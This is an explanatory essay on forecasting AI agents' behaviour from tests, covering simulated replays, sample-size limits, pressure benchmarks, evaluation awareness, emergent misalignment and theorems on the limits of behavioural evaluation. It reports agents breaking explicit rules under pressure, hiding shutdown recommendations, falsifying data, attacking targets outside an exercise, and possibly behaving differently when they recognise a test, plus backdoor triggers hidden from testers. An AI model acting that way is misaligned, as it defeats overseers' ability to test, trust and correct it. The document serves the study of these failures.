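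So far, the method has forecast single replies in a chat. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each depends on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original run. Connecting an unreleased agent to the live systems would be more realistic, but the agent could then delete the files or leak the data that the test is supposed to protect.

Williams and colleagues instead used a language model to simulate the tools. They used about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees' work with Codex, the company's coding agent. When the agent writes a command, the simulator generates a plausible response. To make the responses more realistic, they gave the simulator the original trajectory, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services.

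The team then showed another model pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator and 49.5% of the time with all the additions, which is close to chance. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks this way, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones, though OpenAI describes them as only just within the margin of error.

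This is good evidence that developers can simulate an agent's surroundings, but weaker evidence that they can forecast what a new agent will do. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the study doesn't compare this forecast with GPT-5.5's later conduct. Realism matters most when the new agent acts differently from the old one, but it may also be hardest to achieve then, because the original trajectory helps the simulator less.

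By September 2026, OpenAI was using such simulations to compare agents. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol across more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. The company later added that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If the flags depend on that reasoning, part of the drop could be due to misbehaviour becoming harder to detect.

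### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders can't repeat the main study because only OpenAI has the conversations it used. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to publication in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. Three of the newer models each wrote the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

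The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. In 64% of cases, they correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Without it, the average error for dishonesty and similar misconduct rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although this difference could be due to chance.

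This is a surprisingly good result, considering how differently people use AI now. A regulator could use such data to check whether a company's published rates are roughly plausible, or to compare companies that don't share their data. The regulator couldn't use it to detect a 40% increase in one kind of misbehaviour, like the one OpenAI forecast for sexual content. WildChat consists of chats, so it is little help with agents that use tools.

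### Failures too rare to observe

All these forecasts depend on counting misbehaviour, which is impossible if none occurs in the sample. Suppose that an agent fails with probability p on each task, and that the tasks are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n tasks is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

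Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. If the true rate were above 3/n, a clean record over n trials would occur less than 5% of the time. The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 258 (one model's runs in *AgentHabit*) | 1 in 86 |
| 54,000 (the Codex tasks for GPT-6 Astra) | 1 in 18,000 |
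| 700,000 (the real conversations with GPT-5.4) | 1 in 233,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A developer therefore needs about three million tests without a failure to show that an agent fails less than once in a million tasks. Such rare failures matter if they are severe or the agent is widely used. At that rate, an agent that does ten million tasks a day would fail about ten times a day. OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, which is in line with the table.

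The rule gives the best case, because it assumes that someone notices every failure. If a grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n, and a one-in-a-million claim requires six million tests. Unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour are even harder to find. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated search would reliably find a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, so with 700,000 conversations they could rule out only new kinds that occur more often than about 1 in 35,000. Repeated runs of the same task also provide less evidence than independent tests, so *AgentHabit*, which runs each task three times, supports a weaker conclusion than the table suggests.

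A developer can reduce the number of tests by concentrating on situations where a failure is likely. Suppose a dangerous error can occur only in conversations about doses of medicine, which make up 1% of all conversations. Testing 30,000 of these without finding the error limits the failure rate there to 1 in 10,000, and the rate across all conversations to 1 in a million. Sampling from all conversations would take 100 times as many tests to establish the same limit. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of targeted sampling as a next step, but warn that it won't help if a failure depends on a new ability or tool that old conversations never involve. In the medical example, the saving also depends on the assumption that the error can't occur in the other 99% of conversations, and the 30,000 tests provide no evidence for that.

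## When do agents depart from their profile?

OpenAI forecast how a known model would behave in conversations much like those the company had replayed. An agent can depart from an accurate profile when its circumstances change, when it believes it is being tested, or when somebody modifies it.

### Which circumstances matter

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute studied what makes models do things people haven't authorised (*Propensity Inference*, 2026). They built 11 simulated workplaces, each with an opportunity to misbehave. In one, the agent sorts messages for a chief executive and could hide one that recommends shutting the agent down. In another, a manager asks the agent to send a colleague an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and it could fail to do so.

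The team varied twelve factors. Six are "strategic", meaning they would matter to an agent working out whether misbehaviour would serve its goal. The other six shouldn't affect that calculation, although the team admits the division is a judgement call.

| Strategic | Non-strategic |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent has a stated goal | Instructions to avoid acts that people would object to |
| Whether people's goals conflict with it | Instructions to act alone or to consult people |
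| Whether someone plans to replace or restrict the agent | Instructions on how to reason |
| Whether people will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether misbehaving would achieve anything | Date of the scenario |
| Whether people can read its reasoning | Label that marks its written reasoning |

Across 628,653 runs with 23 models, the two groups of factors had about equal influence. For most models, the strategic factors accounted for between 30% and 70% of what all twelve factors could explain. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the work, acknowledges that other factors might have given a different split.

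The results for single factors are more useful to someone building a profile. A stated goal and a conflict of goals each raised the rate of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5. Instructions to avoid objectionable acts or to consult people lowered it substantially. Human review and the chances that misbehaviour would succeed made less difference. This is some evidence that the models weren't carefully calculating consequences, but the team had also described the conflicts at length and the chances of success more subtly, which may explain part of the difference.

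Goal conflict has a weaker effect than it first appears to. In the newest models, the effect came largely from the chip-purchase scenario, where Claude models often asked the manager to confirm before sending the email. The study counts this as unsanctioned behaviour, but many managers would welcome it. Excluding this scenario and three other ambiguous ones greatly reduced the effects of goals and conflicts in the more capable half of the models.

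The rate of misbehaviour varied greatly by task. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to send the email in 59% of runs and failed to flag a wrong automated decision in 30%, but it failed to report a security incident in only 0.3%. The first versions of the workplaces produced almost no misbehaviour, and the team reworked them until some appeared, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary use and are less trustworthy than the comparisons between conditions.

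### Agents under pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents break an explicit rule when the pressure to finish a task rises. Each of its 979 scenarios gives the agent a safe tool and a dangerous one, either of which would complete the task. The instructions forbid the dangerous tool and describe the harm it would do. The safe tool then returns an error every time, so the agent has to give up, keep trying or break the rule.

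If the agent keeps avoiding the forbidden tool, it receives up to twelve messages of increasing urgency from increasingly senior people. The score is the share of scenarios in which it uses the tool at any point.

| Model | Before any pressure | After up to twelve messages |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% |
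| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o were almost indistinguishable before the pressure began. Based on a profile made without pressure, they would have seemed about equally safe, which would have been badly wrong for two of them. Self-reports would not have helped either, since the models said in over 99% of cases that they weren't allowed to use the tool.

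The messages applied six kinds of pressure: deadlines, financial losses, scarce resources, threats to the agent, offers of more power, and weaker oversight. Claude Sonnet 4 broke the rule in 17.3% of scenarios when resources were scarce and in 7.2% when it stood to gain power. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates ranged from 73.9% to 81.8%, depending on the kind of pressure. Among the four models with published figures for each kind, rates varied far more between models than between kinds of pressure.

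However, the second column also reflects how many chances the agent had. If GPT-4o had a constant 4.7% chance of breaking the rule at each of the 13 stages (one before the messages and one after each), it would break the rule in 1 − 0.953¹³, or 46.5%, of scenarios, almost exactly what Sehwag and colleagues measured. Over 90% of GPT-4o's violations came straight after a pressure message, so the messages probably had some effect, but the total doesn't prove it. The same calculation gives only 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, half its actual rate. Something in the later stages made that model more likely to break the rule, whether it was the pressure or the repeated errors.

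These models are now old, and few real tasks offer a safe tool that always fails alongside a forbidden one that always works. The results are therefore less useful for estimating how often today's agents would give in to pressure than for showing that tests without pressure can miss large differences between agents.

### Recognising a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. It could make any profile that relies on tests unreliable. But a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so researchers have to measure recognition and behaviour change separately.

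How often models say they may be in a test depends heavily on the test. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that it was or might be in a test in 30% of the runs that Järviniemi and colleagues checked, ranging from 2% in one workplace to 69% in another. The rate was extremely low in the environments of *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which studied how models exploit loopholes in their tasks.

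Some newer models show more awareness of being tested than their predecessors, but not all do. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model was in line with its predecessors. In OpenAI's replays of coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

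All these figures cover only what models write. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 didn't always mention when it was aware of being tested, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones using the activations of each of the six models it examined. Asking a model afterwards whether a conversation was a test doesn't show whether it thought so at the time, because it may not have considered the question until asked.

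### Acting on the recognition

The best way to test whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour is to change only that awareness. Comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't is weaker evidence. In the institute's workplaces, a conflict of goals made Claude models more likely both to misbehave and to mention a test, so the two could be correlated without either causing the other.

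Experiments have given mixed results on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. When Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to make it mention tests less, the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several other experiments. In one, adding or removing thoughts about being tested in a model's written reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. In another, the same kind of edit had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models. A third found that the size and direction of the effect varied between models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently in it, though it studied the change in behaviour closely in just one model.

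An evaluator therefore can't correct a profile by a fixed amount. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. According to Transformer, Apollo doesn't regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment, because Astra showed more evaluation awareness. A year earlier, Apollo had a similar doubt about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception, as Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported.

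OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in replayed coding tasks. Astra still received 57% fewer after OpenAI removed every task in which either model mentioned being tested, so stated awareness of being tested can't explain the improvement. The improvement could still be due to a model recognising tests without saying so.

Awareness of being tested can also make a profile look worse than it should, because an agent may take more risks if it thinks nothing around it is real. The AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked software projects outside the exercise, and it often considered whether they were simulated. The institute doesn't yet know how far this influenced the attacks. If Astra attacked only what it correctly judged to be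 fake, the results would be much weaker evidence of real danger. However, in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then went beyond what they were allowed to do.

### A new version, instruction or tool name

OpenAI's tests in realistic office software show how much a new version or an added instruction can change an agent's behaviour. The tests are deliberately difficult, with ambiguous requests and complicated permissions. OpenAI ran them with and without a confirmation policy, which lists the actions that need the user's approval.

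| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leaked data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

A company that kept using Sol's profile after the upgrade would have overestimated the risk, which is safer than underestimating it. It would also have overestimated the effect of the policy, which more than halved Sol's overall rate but barely changed Astra's.

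An upgrade can improve some behaviours and worsen others. Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall but more for searching for passwords and other credentials. Claude Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier Claude models to ignore explicit constraints, but it accepts unverifiable claims of permission more readily than Claude Opus 5. A customer who checks only the overall score could miss a change in a behaviour they care about.

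Small changes to the harness can also change how an agent behaves. Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names but left their functions and the warnings about them unchanged. The share of scenarios in which models used the tool under pressure rose from 46.9% to 64.2% on average, and from 15.8% to 59.3% for o4-mini. A programmer who renamed an agent's tools would probably not think to retest its behaviour.

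### Narrow training with broad effects

Many companies fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. The purpose is usually narrow, but fine-tuning can change the model's conduct in unrelated areas. When narrow training leads to misbehaviour across a wide range of tasks, researchers call it *emergent misalignment*. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things. Researchers still disagree about the cause.

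Researchers also disagree about how common the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes it as robust across model families and sizes, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently, across repeated training runs with different random seeds, in only 2 of 12 models with downloadable weights. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, and the effect was generally more severe in larger models. That is a reason for caution about today's strongest models, although the study covered few closed models.

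The same study found that models usually learn the intended task before misalignment appears. In most cases, stopping training early avoided the problem and kept over 90% of task performance. Companies that fine-tune a model can therefore reduce the risk considerably, provided they test its general conduct during training as well as its skill at the new task.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work on three countermeasures that made misalignment rarer, but particular cues in the prompt, some of them entirely harmless, could still trigger it. A profile built from prompts without those cues would miss this misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions it would later answer badly, so developers may get some warning beforehand.

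### Can a profile list the circumstances?

A defender of profiles can reply that an agent hasn't departed from its profile if the profile covers its behaviour in each circumstance. Such a *conditional profile* might list an agent as following its rules 98% of the time in calm conditions and 60% under a deadline. The reply is good in principle and fits the definition of a disposition that Voudouris and colleagues use, but the number of circumstances makes it difficult to apply.

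Twelve factors with two settings each give 2¹², or 4,096, combinations. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 runs without a failure to show that an agent misbehaves less than 1% of the time in one combination. Testing every combination this way would take about 1.2 million runs for a single task, and someone would have to repeat them for every new version. The institute's factors actually had between two and eight settings, which gives 7,372,800 combinations in a workplace that uses every factor.

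The institute had about 2,500 runs for each pairing of a model with a workplace, which is less than one per combination even with two settings each. It managed with so few by choosing every factor's setting at random in each run and fitting this formula:

odds of unsanctioned behaviour = e^(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the behaviour. The number b sets the starting level, and each c is the effect of one factor's current setting. Each term added to the exponent multiplies the odds. If an agent misbehaves 5% of the time, its odds are 1 to 19. If a stated goal and a conflict each multiply the odds by 1.5, they rise to 2.25 to 19, a probability of 10.6%.

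With two settings per factor, the formula needs 13 numbers instead of 4,096. Every run helps estimate all 13, because each run has a setting for every factor. The formula can then predict the rate for a combination that nobody has tried.

This works only if each factor has the same effect whatever the others are. If oversight halved the odds of misconduct for an agent with a stated goal and doubled them for an agent without one, a formula with a single number for oversight would show almost no effect and be wrong in both cases. Järviniemi and colleagues tested for a few such interactions, found none statistically significant, and didn't search further because they expected interactions to be smaller than the main effects. They may be right about their workplaces. But OpenAI's confirmation policy cut the odds of an unintended outcome by 62% for Sol and only 12% for Astra, so an effect measured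 on one model may not predict the effect on another.

To check how well the formula fits, the institute also ran the same combinations 30 times each for a selection of models and workplaces, measuring how much of the variation in behaviour came from the conditions rather than chance. A larger version of the formula, with extra details specific to each workplace, explained roughly half of the variation due to conditions on average. The twelve factors alone often explained much less. A conditional profile like this can identify which conditions deserve attention, but its prediction for any one combination could be far off.

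Random sampling is also poor at finding a behaviour that needs an unusual combination. If an agent misbehaves in just one of the 4,096 combinations, and all are equally likely, 2,500 random runs have a 54% chance of missing that combination.

Someone who deploys an agent can avoid much of this testing by holding some conditions constant. Fixing six of the twelve factors leaves 64 combinations to test. Clear instructions can also reduce the risk. In the institute's hacking exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A company can set an agent's instructions and tools, but it can't control whether the agent treats its work as a test.

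## What can observed behaviour not settle?

An overseer who finds that an agent breaks rules under a deadline can add deadlines to the tests. But even unlimited records of the agent's behaviour would leave some uncertainty about what it would do in a new setting. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), Bellot, Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind worked out how much. They imagine an agent that knows exactly what its actions achieve in one setting and always picks the action it expects to work best. They ask what someone who has seen everything the agent does in that setting can predict about its behaviour in another.

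### One record, two internal models

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and tries to help as many patients as possible. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, Z, which can be 0 or 1. The patients fall into five equal-sized groups that differ in ways nobody records. When the AI tried both treatments, 40% of patients recovered with treatment 0 and 60% with treatment 1, so it now prefers treatment 1.

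Suppose a hospital wants to use this AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1. The AI's prescriptions will depend on its internal model, meaning its beliefs about what causes what. Bellot and colleagues describe two models, here called A and B, that fit the record perfectly. Each cell of the table shows first whether a group recovers with treatment 0, then whether it recovers with treatment 1.

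| Group (20% each) | Usual Z | On record | Second drug, model A | Second drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| **Share that recovers** | | **0.4 / 0.6** | **0.2 / 0.8** | **0.8 / 0.4** |

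Groups 1 and 4 already have Z at 1, so the second drug changes nothing for them and the two models make the same predictions. Their predictions differ for groups 2, 3 and 5, because nobody has seen those patients with Z at 1. An AI with model A will prescribe treatment 1 to patients on the second drug, and an AI with model B will prescribe treatment 0.

The AI has one particular model and will act on it, so only the observer is uncertain here. If the hospital found out which model the AI has, it would know what the AI will prescribe but not whether the prescription is good, because the AI's beliefs about the second drug could be wrong.

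### What an observer can rule out

Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* in a new setting if an observer can rule out at least one decision, whichever of the possible internal models the agent has. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out every decision except one. The two definitions are equivalent when there are only two possible decisions.

To rule out treatment 0, an observer has to show that the AI expects treatment 1 to do better under every model that fits the record. Of the 40% of patients who already have Z at 1, all recover with treatment 1 and half recover with treatment 0. The other 60% could do anything once the second drug changes their blood pressure. The AI may therefore expect treatment 1 to cure between 40% and 100% of patients, and treatment 0 to cure between 20% and 80%. The worst cases are:

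smallest lead of treatment 1 over treatment 0 = 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4

smallest lead of treatment 0 over treatment 1 = 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8

Both numbers are negative, so the observer can't rule out that treatment 0 looks worse to the AI than treatment 1, or the reverse. Model B gives the −0.4. Model A puts treatment 0 behind by only 0.6. Another model gives the −0.8, and in it the second drug makes treatment 1 work for everybody and treatment 0 work only for group 4.

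The main theorem extends this reasoning to any number of decisions. An observer can rule out a decision if and only if some alternative would still beat it when every unobserved case goes badly for the alternative and well for the decision. This requires that the new condition was already common in the old setting and that the alternative did clearly better under it. In the medical example, the observer could predict treatment 1 if more than two thirds of the patients, instead of 40%, had Z at 1 to begin with.

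### Changing the assumptions

The calculation assumes that the AI's beliefs about the original setting are exactly right, and that the observer knows the AI's goal and what the second drug does. Bellot and colleagues also work out what happens when these assumptions fail.

| Situation | Smallest lead of treatment 1 | Smallest lead of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | −0.4 | −0.8 |
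| The AI's beliefs are only roughly right | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI has its own idea of recovery, which matches at least 90% of measured recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The observer knows that blood pressure will change, but not how | −1 | −1 |

A lead of −1 means that the AI might expect one treatment to cure nobody and the other to cure everybody, so the record is no help. The record is also useless if the observer knows nothing about how the AI's goal relates to the measured one. This is a serious problem for agents that run on language models, because their training mixes several methods and nobody can write down one quantity that they maximise. For such agents, the true limits may be worse than those in the first row.

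In another way, the limits are too pessimistic, because they allow for every internal model that fits the record, including far-fetched ones. A doctor might find it hard to believe model B, in which a change in blood pressure makes treatment 0 work for two more groups and stops treatment 1 from working for group 2. Bellot and colleagues show that the limits tighten if the observer knows something about which causes are at work. OpenAI's forecasts, which were typically off by a factor of 1.5, also suggest that predictions are often much better than the worst case when new conditions resemble old ones.

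### Beliefs about fairness and harm

An agent's behaviour also cannot settle whether it believes it is treating people fairly. Bellot and colleagues use a counterfactual definition, on which a decision is fair to someone if the agent expects it would have turned out equally well had the person belonged to another group. Suppose an agent lends money to women, and 70% of them repay. Its behaviour is compatible with believing that any share of these women, from none to all, would have repaid if they had been men. The repayment rate it expects in that case could therefore differ from the actual rate by anything from −70 to +30 percentage points.

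The range always includes zero, so an observer can never prove that the agent believes its decisions are unfair. The range is also always 100 points wide, so an observer can never show that the agent believes its decisions are even close to fair.

Behaviour reveals a little more about harm. Under the definition Bellot and colleagues use, a decision harms a patient who would have done better under some default decision. If two treatments each cure half of all patients, the AI may believe that they cure the same people, so choosing one over the other harms nobody, or that they cure opposite halves, so the choice harms half the patients. But if a treatment cures everyone, an AI with accurate beliefs can't think that choosing it harms anybody.

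These results limit behavioural oversight less than they seem to, because they concern what an agent believes about situations that nobody can observe, such as how a patient who took a treatment would have fared without it. A regulator can still submit the same loan application under a man's name and a woman's name and compare the decisions. This tests the kind of fairness that matters for many purposes.

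### Tests that can't separate two agents

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a more general result about tests of whether an AI has the goals its developers intended. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The testers see only a finite set of interactions.
2. The agent can respond to cues that are related to whether it is in a test.
3. There are two hypotheses about the agent that predict the same behaviour in every tested interaction and different behaviour elsewhere.

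Therefore, no test limited to those interactions can show which hypothesis is true. If every action in every tested interaction is as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, then so is every possible set of results, and no result can favour either hypothesis.

The third assumption nearly contains the conclusion, and the proof doesn't need the second. To that extent, the theorem restates the ordinary problem of induction. Someone who has seen a thousand white swans in Europe can't tell from that whether all swans are white or only European ones. Santos-Grueiro accepts that the result is closely related to older work on how evidence underdetermines theories and to the known limits of testing software without reading its code.

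Test cues do add to the ordinary problem of induction, however. Looking at more swans in more places helps establish what colour swans are, because being observed doesn't change their colour. But if an agent responds to signs of a test, as some models appear to, no number of tests with those signs will show how it behaves without them.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a bridge over lava. One is always careful, and the other takes risky shortcuts wherever guardrails are sparse. In 100,000 test runs where every bridge had guardrails, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the risky one 0.008%. When half the bridges had no guardrails, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the risky one 48.381%. A few tests without guardrails would have revealed the difference, so the choice of tests mattered far more than their number.

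People often reply that training is unlikely to produce an agent that switches behaviour in tests, because training favours simple solutions and switching adds complexity. Santos-Grueiro answers this by training a small language model to switch between two harmless behaviours depending on its instructions. This shows that developers can easily produce such a switch on purpose, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training would produce one by accident.

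More encouragingly, the paper also shows that an agent can treat tests differently only as far as they look different to it. Santos-Grueiro states this limit in terms of information theory, but a simpler version uses guessing accuracy. If half of an agent's tasks are tests, and the best possible guesser, seeing everything the agent sees, could tell tests from real tasks 55% of the time, then no behaviour can be more than 2 × 0.55 − 1, or 10 percentage points, more common in real use than in tests. Realistic tests such as OpenAI's replays therefore give real protection against frequent misbehaviour, but much less against rare disasters. To guarantee that a harmful act is at most 0.01 percentage points more common in real use, the best possible guesser would have to be right no more than 50.005% of the time, which nobody could realistically verify.

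### How large the error can be

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, puts numbers on the problem. Suppose that a dangerous condition makes up a share ε of the tests and a larger share δ of real use, and that the agent's failure rate is higher by L in that condition. For any way of estimating the real failure rate from m random tests, there are agents for which the average error is at least

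(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose owner lives where it always snows. If snow appears in 1 in 10,000 test drives and raises the failure rate by 40 percentage points, then 1,000 test drives leave an average error of at least 9 points in the estimate of that owner's failure rate. After 30,000 drives, the minimum error falls to 0.5 points. The rule of three would also suggest 30,000 tests for a condition this rare, so this result, too, is mostly a precise form of the familiar point that small samples can miss rare conditions.

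A stronger result from Srivastava is that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there could be a model that behaves dangerously only when its input contains a secret that no tester with realistic computing power could find. More testing would not help against such a model, even if the testers chose their questions cleverly. Someone would probably have to build the secret in deliberately, so this is mainly a reason to worry about sabotage.

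Both authors recommend evidence from inside the model, which Srivastava lists alongside other safeguards such as monitoring after release. But activations recorded during tests are also a finite sample, and two models could match on all of them and still differ elsewhere. The weights are better evidence in principle, because they determine how the model responds to every possible input. But someone has to interpret them, and more than one explanation may fit. Srivastava's comparison also somewhat favours white-box methods, because it gives only the white-box evaluator examples from real use. A black-box evaluator with the same examples could run the model on them and count the failures.

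### Right conduct for the wrong reasons

Some philosophers hold that knowing what a system would do in every possible situation would still leave something unknown about it. The best-known argument for this is in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which defends *psychologism*, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

Block imagines programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies all make sense. A simple machine searches the list for a conversation that begins with whatever the user has typed, and prints the next line. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block holds that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. Similarly, someone can seem to be a chess genius by playing two grandmasters at once and copying each one's moves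 against the other.

Nobody could build Block's machine, because if users had just ten things to say at each of 100 turns, its list would have to contain 10^100 conversations, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. This doesn't undermine the argument, which is about what intelligence is and requires only that the machine be possible in principle. But it matters to an overseer, because any system that can exist must produce most of its answers by some more general method, and its behaviour is evidence about that method.

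Block's argument also doesn't show that an agent is untrustworthy when we know everything it will do. Someone who only wanted to forecast the machine's replies for an hour could treat it as Aunt Bertha and make no mistakes. The first mistake would come in the sixty-first minute, when the list of replies runs out. Someone who knew the mechanism would have expected this, unlike someone who had only talked to the machine. So for an overseer, the mechanism matters mainly because it helps to predict behaviour outside the observed range.

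*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026) applies a similar distinction to ethics. It separates moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them for the right reasons, and warns that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the authors works, the team thinks competence is probably the best evidence that a model will behave well at scale. On this view too, reasons matter partly because they help predict behaviour. An agent that returns an overpayment because the money belongs to the customer will probably do so when there is no audit, but one that returns it to pass an audit may not.

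### Why accountability needs reasons

Reasons may also matter for accountability, as well as for prediction. *Follow the Norm* (2026) uses a standard definition of accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to others who can question and judge it. A bank can't justify refusing a loan by saying that its agent refuses 8% of such applications, even if the bank predicted that figure exactly. The applicant needs to know what counted against her so that she can dispute it.

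This argument needs an account of who owes the reasons. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that the person who deploys the agent owes them, and must answer for what the agent does even when not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. Their example is a research group leader whose agent handles her email. She can't check dozens of messages an hour, so she sets rules in advance, decides which messages the agent must pass to her, and later reviews what it did and improves the rules.

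Suppose the agent leaks a colleague's unpublished results. The research leader can use the agent's behavioural profile to explain why she trusted it with her email if, for example, the agent had kept such material confidential in thousands of similar messages. But the profile doesn't explain why the agent leaked the results this time, and the colleague may reasonably want to know that too.

Baum and colleagues also require the agent's behaviour to *track* the right reasons, meaning that the agent would have acted differently if those reasons had been different. A self-driving car might brake and merge perfectly and still ignore its owner's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. Researchers can test for tracking without access to an agent's internals by changing the reason and watching what happens, as Wang did by hiding the headlines. As with any behavioural test, doubts remain about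 how the agent would act in conditions researchers have not observed.

Asking the agent to explain itself may not help much. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) points out that having to give reasons restrains human officials partly because they care about their reputations and their colleagues' approval. A model has no career to protect. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) warns that if a system seems to give its own reasons, people may blame it instead of the humans responsible for it.

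### Acting on partial knowledge

Overseers rarely need to know exactly what an agent will do. If a hospital's AI can choose among ten treatments and only one is dangerous, it may be enough to rule out that one, which requires only weak predictability. This is a good reply to Bellot and colleagues' result, but an observer can rule out a decision only by showing that the agent itself expects another to work better. If the dangerous treatment looks best by the agent's own standard, more observation will only confirm the danger. It is then safer to remove the option, just as a broker that refuses to lend to trading agents doesn't have to predict whether they would borrow.

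Wider observation also narrows the range of possible internal models. Bellot and colleagues prove that their limits get tighter when the observer has seen the agent in several settings, and a trial with patients on the second drug would settle the medical example. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove something stronger about agents that are good at goals with many steps. An observer can work out the probabilities that govern such an agent's environment from its choices alone. The method is to offer the agent a goal that it can reach in either of two ways and see which it tries, since a competent agent will choose the likelier one. By varying the alternatives, the observer gradually closes in on each probability. The error is at most

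√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here P is the true probability that an action has a given result, n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is how far its success rate falls short of the best possible. If P is 0.5 and the agent performs as well as possible (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.10 for goals of 51 steps and 0.01 for goals of 5,001 steps. In a small simulated world, the method worked well even though the agents failed completely at some goals. The proof covers only environments that the agent can fully observe, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to partially observable ones.

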